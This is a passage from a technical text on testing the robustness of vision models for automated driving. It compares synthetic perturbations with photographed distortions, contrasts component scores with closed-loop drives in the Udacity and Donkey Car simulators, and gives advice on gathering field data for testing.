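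Earlier work had already shown that practice on listed changes may not help with others. Wei and colleagues cite studies from 2021 and 2022 in which synthetic robustness did not carry over evenly to natural changes or to changes that looked different. Baek and colleagues provide an example. They took a ResNet-50 and trained it further on 1,000 pictures, with and without heavy digital distortion, and with half of the pictures replaced by photographs from ImageNet-ES:

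| Further training | Original files | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With heavy digital distortion | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| With ImageNet-ES photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| With both | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Digital distortion raised the ImageNet-C score by 6.4 percentage points without improving accuracy on the photographs. The drop of half a point on ImageNet-ES is too small to show that distortion did harm. The training photographs showed different pictures from the test photographs but were taken in the same room with the same screen and camera, so the result in the third row may be partly due to training under the test's conditions.

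These results come from brief training on a small set. In the earlier table, the ResNet-50 that was trained with the same distortion methods but much more data beat the ordinary version by 11 points on the photographed screen. Training on digital distortions may therefore help with real changes when the rest of the training is broad enough.

To test newer models on unfamiliar changes, Li, Klein and colleagues designed six that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. Among nine models trained on LAION data, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks. Models that perform similarly on ImageNet-C can differ greatly on changes they weren't trained on. The spread was larger partly because the researchers chose changes on which models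 varied and set the strongest level so that accuracy fell to chance for either people or a particular model.

*LAION-C* includes mosaics of smaller pictures, which no road camera will produce, so it doesn't measure performance in use. Training a model on blur is reasonable if the camera will often be out of focus, because the model may actually get better at reading blurred pictures. But a good score on changes used in training shouldn't be treated as evidence about other changes. An acceptance report should therefore state which families of changes the developer used in training, and a tester can keep a few others secret.

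*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* offers more encouraging evidence. The researchers trained DAVE-2, a neural network that controls a simulated car's steering and speed, on new roads with synthetic perturbations. It then completed 57% of test drives in simulated fog, up from 14%, and 78% in simulated rain, up from 42%. But success in clear weather also rose, from 64% to 78%, so some of the gain may come from training on more roads. Training a second copy on the same roads without perturbations would have separated the two effects. The library also included fog perturbations, so the fog drives did not test a new kind of change.

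The largest improvement in the paper, from 5% to 85% under a dark sky, probably rests on a misprint. The table lists only seven failures on the 15 roads before the extra training, and its other percentages follow a pattern that would make the 5% figure 50%.

### Component errors and driving failures

*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* also compares the effects of a library on a component and on a complete driving system. The researchers found 38 kinds of perturbation in the literature and kept 32. They dropped five, such as reflections and large rotations, because they distorted the scene too much, and a sixth, zoom blur, because it took too long to compute during driving. Each perturbation had five levels, and the strongest was just weak enough that the researchers could still understand the scene.

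The component was SegFormer, a model that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, vehicle and so on. Its score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and correct labels overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. For the system test, DAVE-2 drove ten roads at each level in the Udacity and Donkey Car simulators, for a total of 50 drives per perturbation in each simulator. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds.

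| Perturbation | SegFormer's IoU | Successful drives, Udacity | Successful drives, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Blending of image regions | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| Scrambled frequencies | 0.50 | 56% | 46% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Increased saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
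| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Sideways shift | not tested | 20% | 64% |

The two levels of testing did not agree. Impulse noise degraded the pixel labels as much as any other perturbation but caused almost no failed drives, while snow hardly affected the labels but caused 70% of the drives in Udacity to fail. IoU and the share of successful drives were almost uncorrelated across the 31 perturbation settings that the table lists for both levels (0.09 for Udacity and −0.15 for Donkey Car), so the component scores would not have predicted which perturbations make the car fail.

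However, SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different models with different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. A fairer comparison would score DAVE-2's steering on individual recorded images and then let the same model drive. The benchmark paper cites earlier studies that found tests on recorded images inadequate for revealing failures of the whole system, but doesn't include such a comparison.

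The choice of simulator also mattered. Driving results from Udacity and Donkey Car had a correlation of only 0.30 over the same 31 settings, although both used the DAVE-2 design. The researchers attribute this to how the cars move, since Udacity models wheel friction and Donkey Car uses a simpler calculation. Testers would get a different list of dangerous perturbations depending on which simulator they used.

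Some drives failed for reasons other than leaving the lane. All 27 drives that failed under increased saturation in Donkey Car ran out of time. A test that scores only the steering angle, as *DeepTest* did, can't detect a car that drives too slowly. Zigzag lines caused no failed drives, but they made the car's path in Udacity much less steady. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the operator requires.

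### Running a library in closed loop

Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026), in *PerturbationDrive*, describe an extended version of the software behind these drives. It can test recorded pictures, but it can also run a library in closed loop, which means that each answer from the model affects the next input:

1. The simulator produces the view from the car's camera.
2. PerturbationDrive alters the picture and passes it to the driving model.
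3. The model chooses the steering and speed.
4. The simulator moves the car accordingly, and the new position determines the next picture.

The software has to alter each picture within about 33 milliseconds to sustain 30 pictures per second. Otherwise, the delay itself could cause a crash.

A simple calculation shows why scores on separate pictures can mislead. Let e be the car's distance from the centre of the lane. At each step, the model corrects part of this offset, leaving a share a of it, and makes a new error b:

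next e = a × e + b.

If b is constant and a is below 1, the offset settles at b / (1 − a). If b is random with an average of zero and a typical size of s, the offset has a typical size of s / √(1 − a²). Suppose that the car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, so the car starts to leave the lane at an offset of 85 centimetres:

| Case | New error per step | Share of offset left | Resulting offset |
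|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error, strong correction | 2 cm to the left | 0.9 | 20 cm |
| Constant error, weak correction | 2 cm to the left | 0.99 | Over 85 cm after 56 steps |
| Random error, strong correction | About 5 cm either way | 0.9 | About 11 cm |

In the first two cases, the model makes the same error when the car is in the centre of the lane, but only the second car leaves the lane. Pictures recorded by a careful driver show few views from near the edge, so a test on those pictures can miss the weak correction. In the third case, the error on each picture is the largest of the three, but the errors mostly cancel out and the car stays closest to the centre. Scores on separate pictures can therefore overstate or understate how well the model keeps the car in its lane.

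Whether steering errors cancel out depends partly on how the perturbation changes over time. New random noise in each picture may push the steering left and then right, but a raindrop on the lens covers much the same part of the road for many pictures in a row and may push the steering the same way each time. PerturbationDrive can simulate drops and snowflakes that slide across the lens, and rain and smoke that move naturally from one picture to the next.

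The software offers two ways to save time. Its greedy mode increases the strength of a perturbation until the car fails, then moves on to the next perturbation. This finds the lowest strength that caused a failure but doesn't show whether the car would fail at higher strengths. Its search mode uses an evolutionary algorithm to vary the road's turns and curvature along with the type and strength of the perturbation.

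Leonhard and colleagues ranked 49 perturbation types by harm in 2,450 simulated drives with DAVE-2, because the search needs them in that order. The order may not hold for another driving model, since DAVE-2's own results differed so much between simulators. Leonhard and colleagues report no comparison between scores on recorded pictures and results in closed loop, so for this library it is unknown how often the two disagree for the same model.

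A closed-loop test in a simulator also has the first two problems in this section. The snow is still synthetic, and the simulator contains only the roads and events someone has programmed.

### Field data to add

A tester can start by photographing a small set of scenes with the camera that the system will use, leaving its automatic exposure and processing on. The tester should photograph each scene in easy and difficult conditions, to compare the model's answers on the real dark picture with its answers on an artificially darkened copy of the bright one. The method of Wei and colleagues can help choose which scenes to photograph first, but it missed a third of the failures on the screen and more than half of those on prints, even under mild conditions. The tester should therefore add scenes chosen at random and use only those to estimate the failure rate.

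Testers can't schedule snow or heavy rain, but they can use existing photographs to check whether the library's severity levels are plausible. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, requires each level of synthetic rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather photographs on selected measures of appearance. This checks the images' appearance, but not whether models rank in the same order in real weather. The upper limit may also be too low for a safety test, because a tenth of the real photographs exceed it on any given measure.

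Changes missing from the library will appear only in operation. To find them, the operator can keep a random sample of inputs, along with every known failure, and have people label them. The tester can then try to match each failure to a condition in the library. A failure without a match suggests that the library lacks a family of perturbations. If a failure matches a condition the model had passed, the library's simulation of that condition may be too easy.

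For a car or robot, the records should include its position, speed and commands as well as separate pictures, so that the tester can replay the same route in the simulator and check whether the car drifts or slows down in the same places. If an operator already has field results for several older versions of a model, the tester can run those versions through the library too. If the library ranks them differently from the field results, it is a poor basis for choosing the next version.
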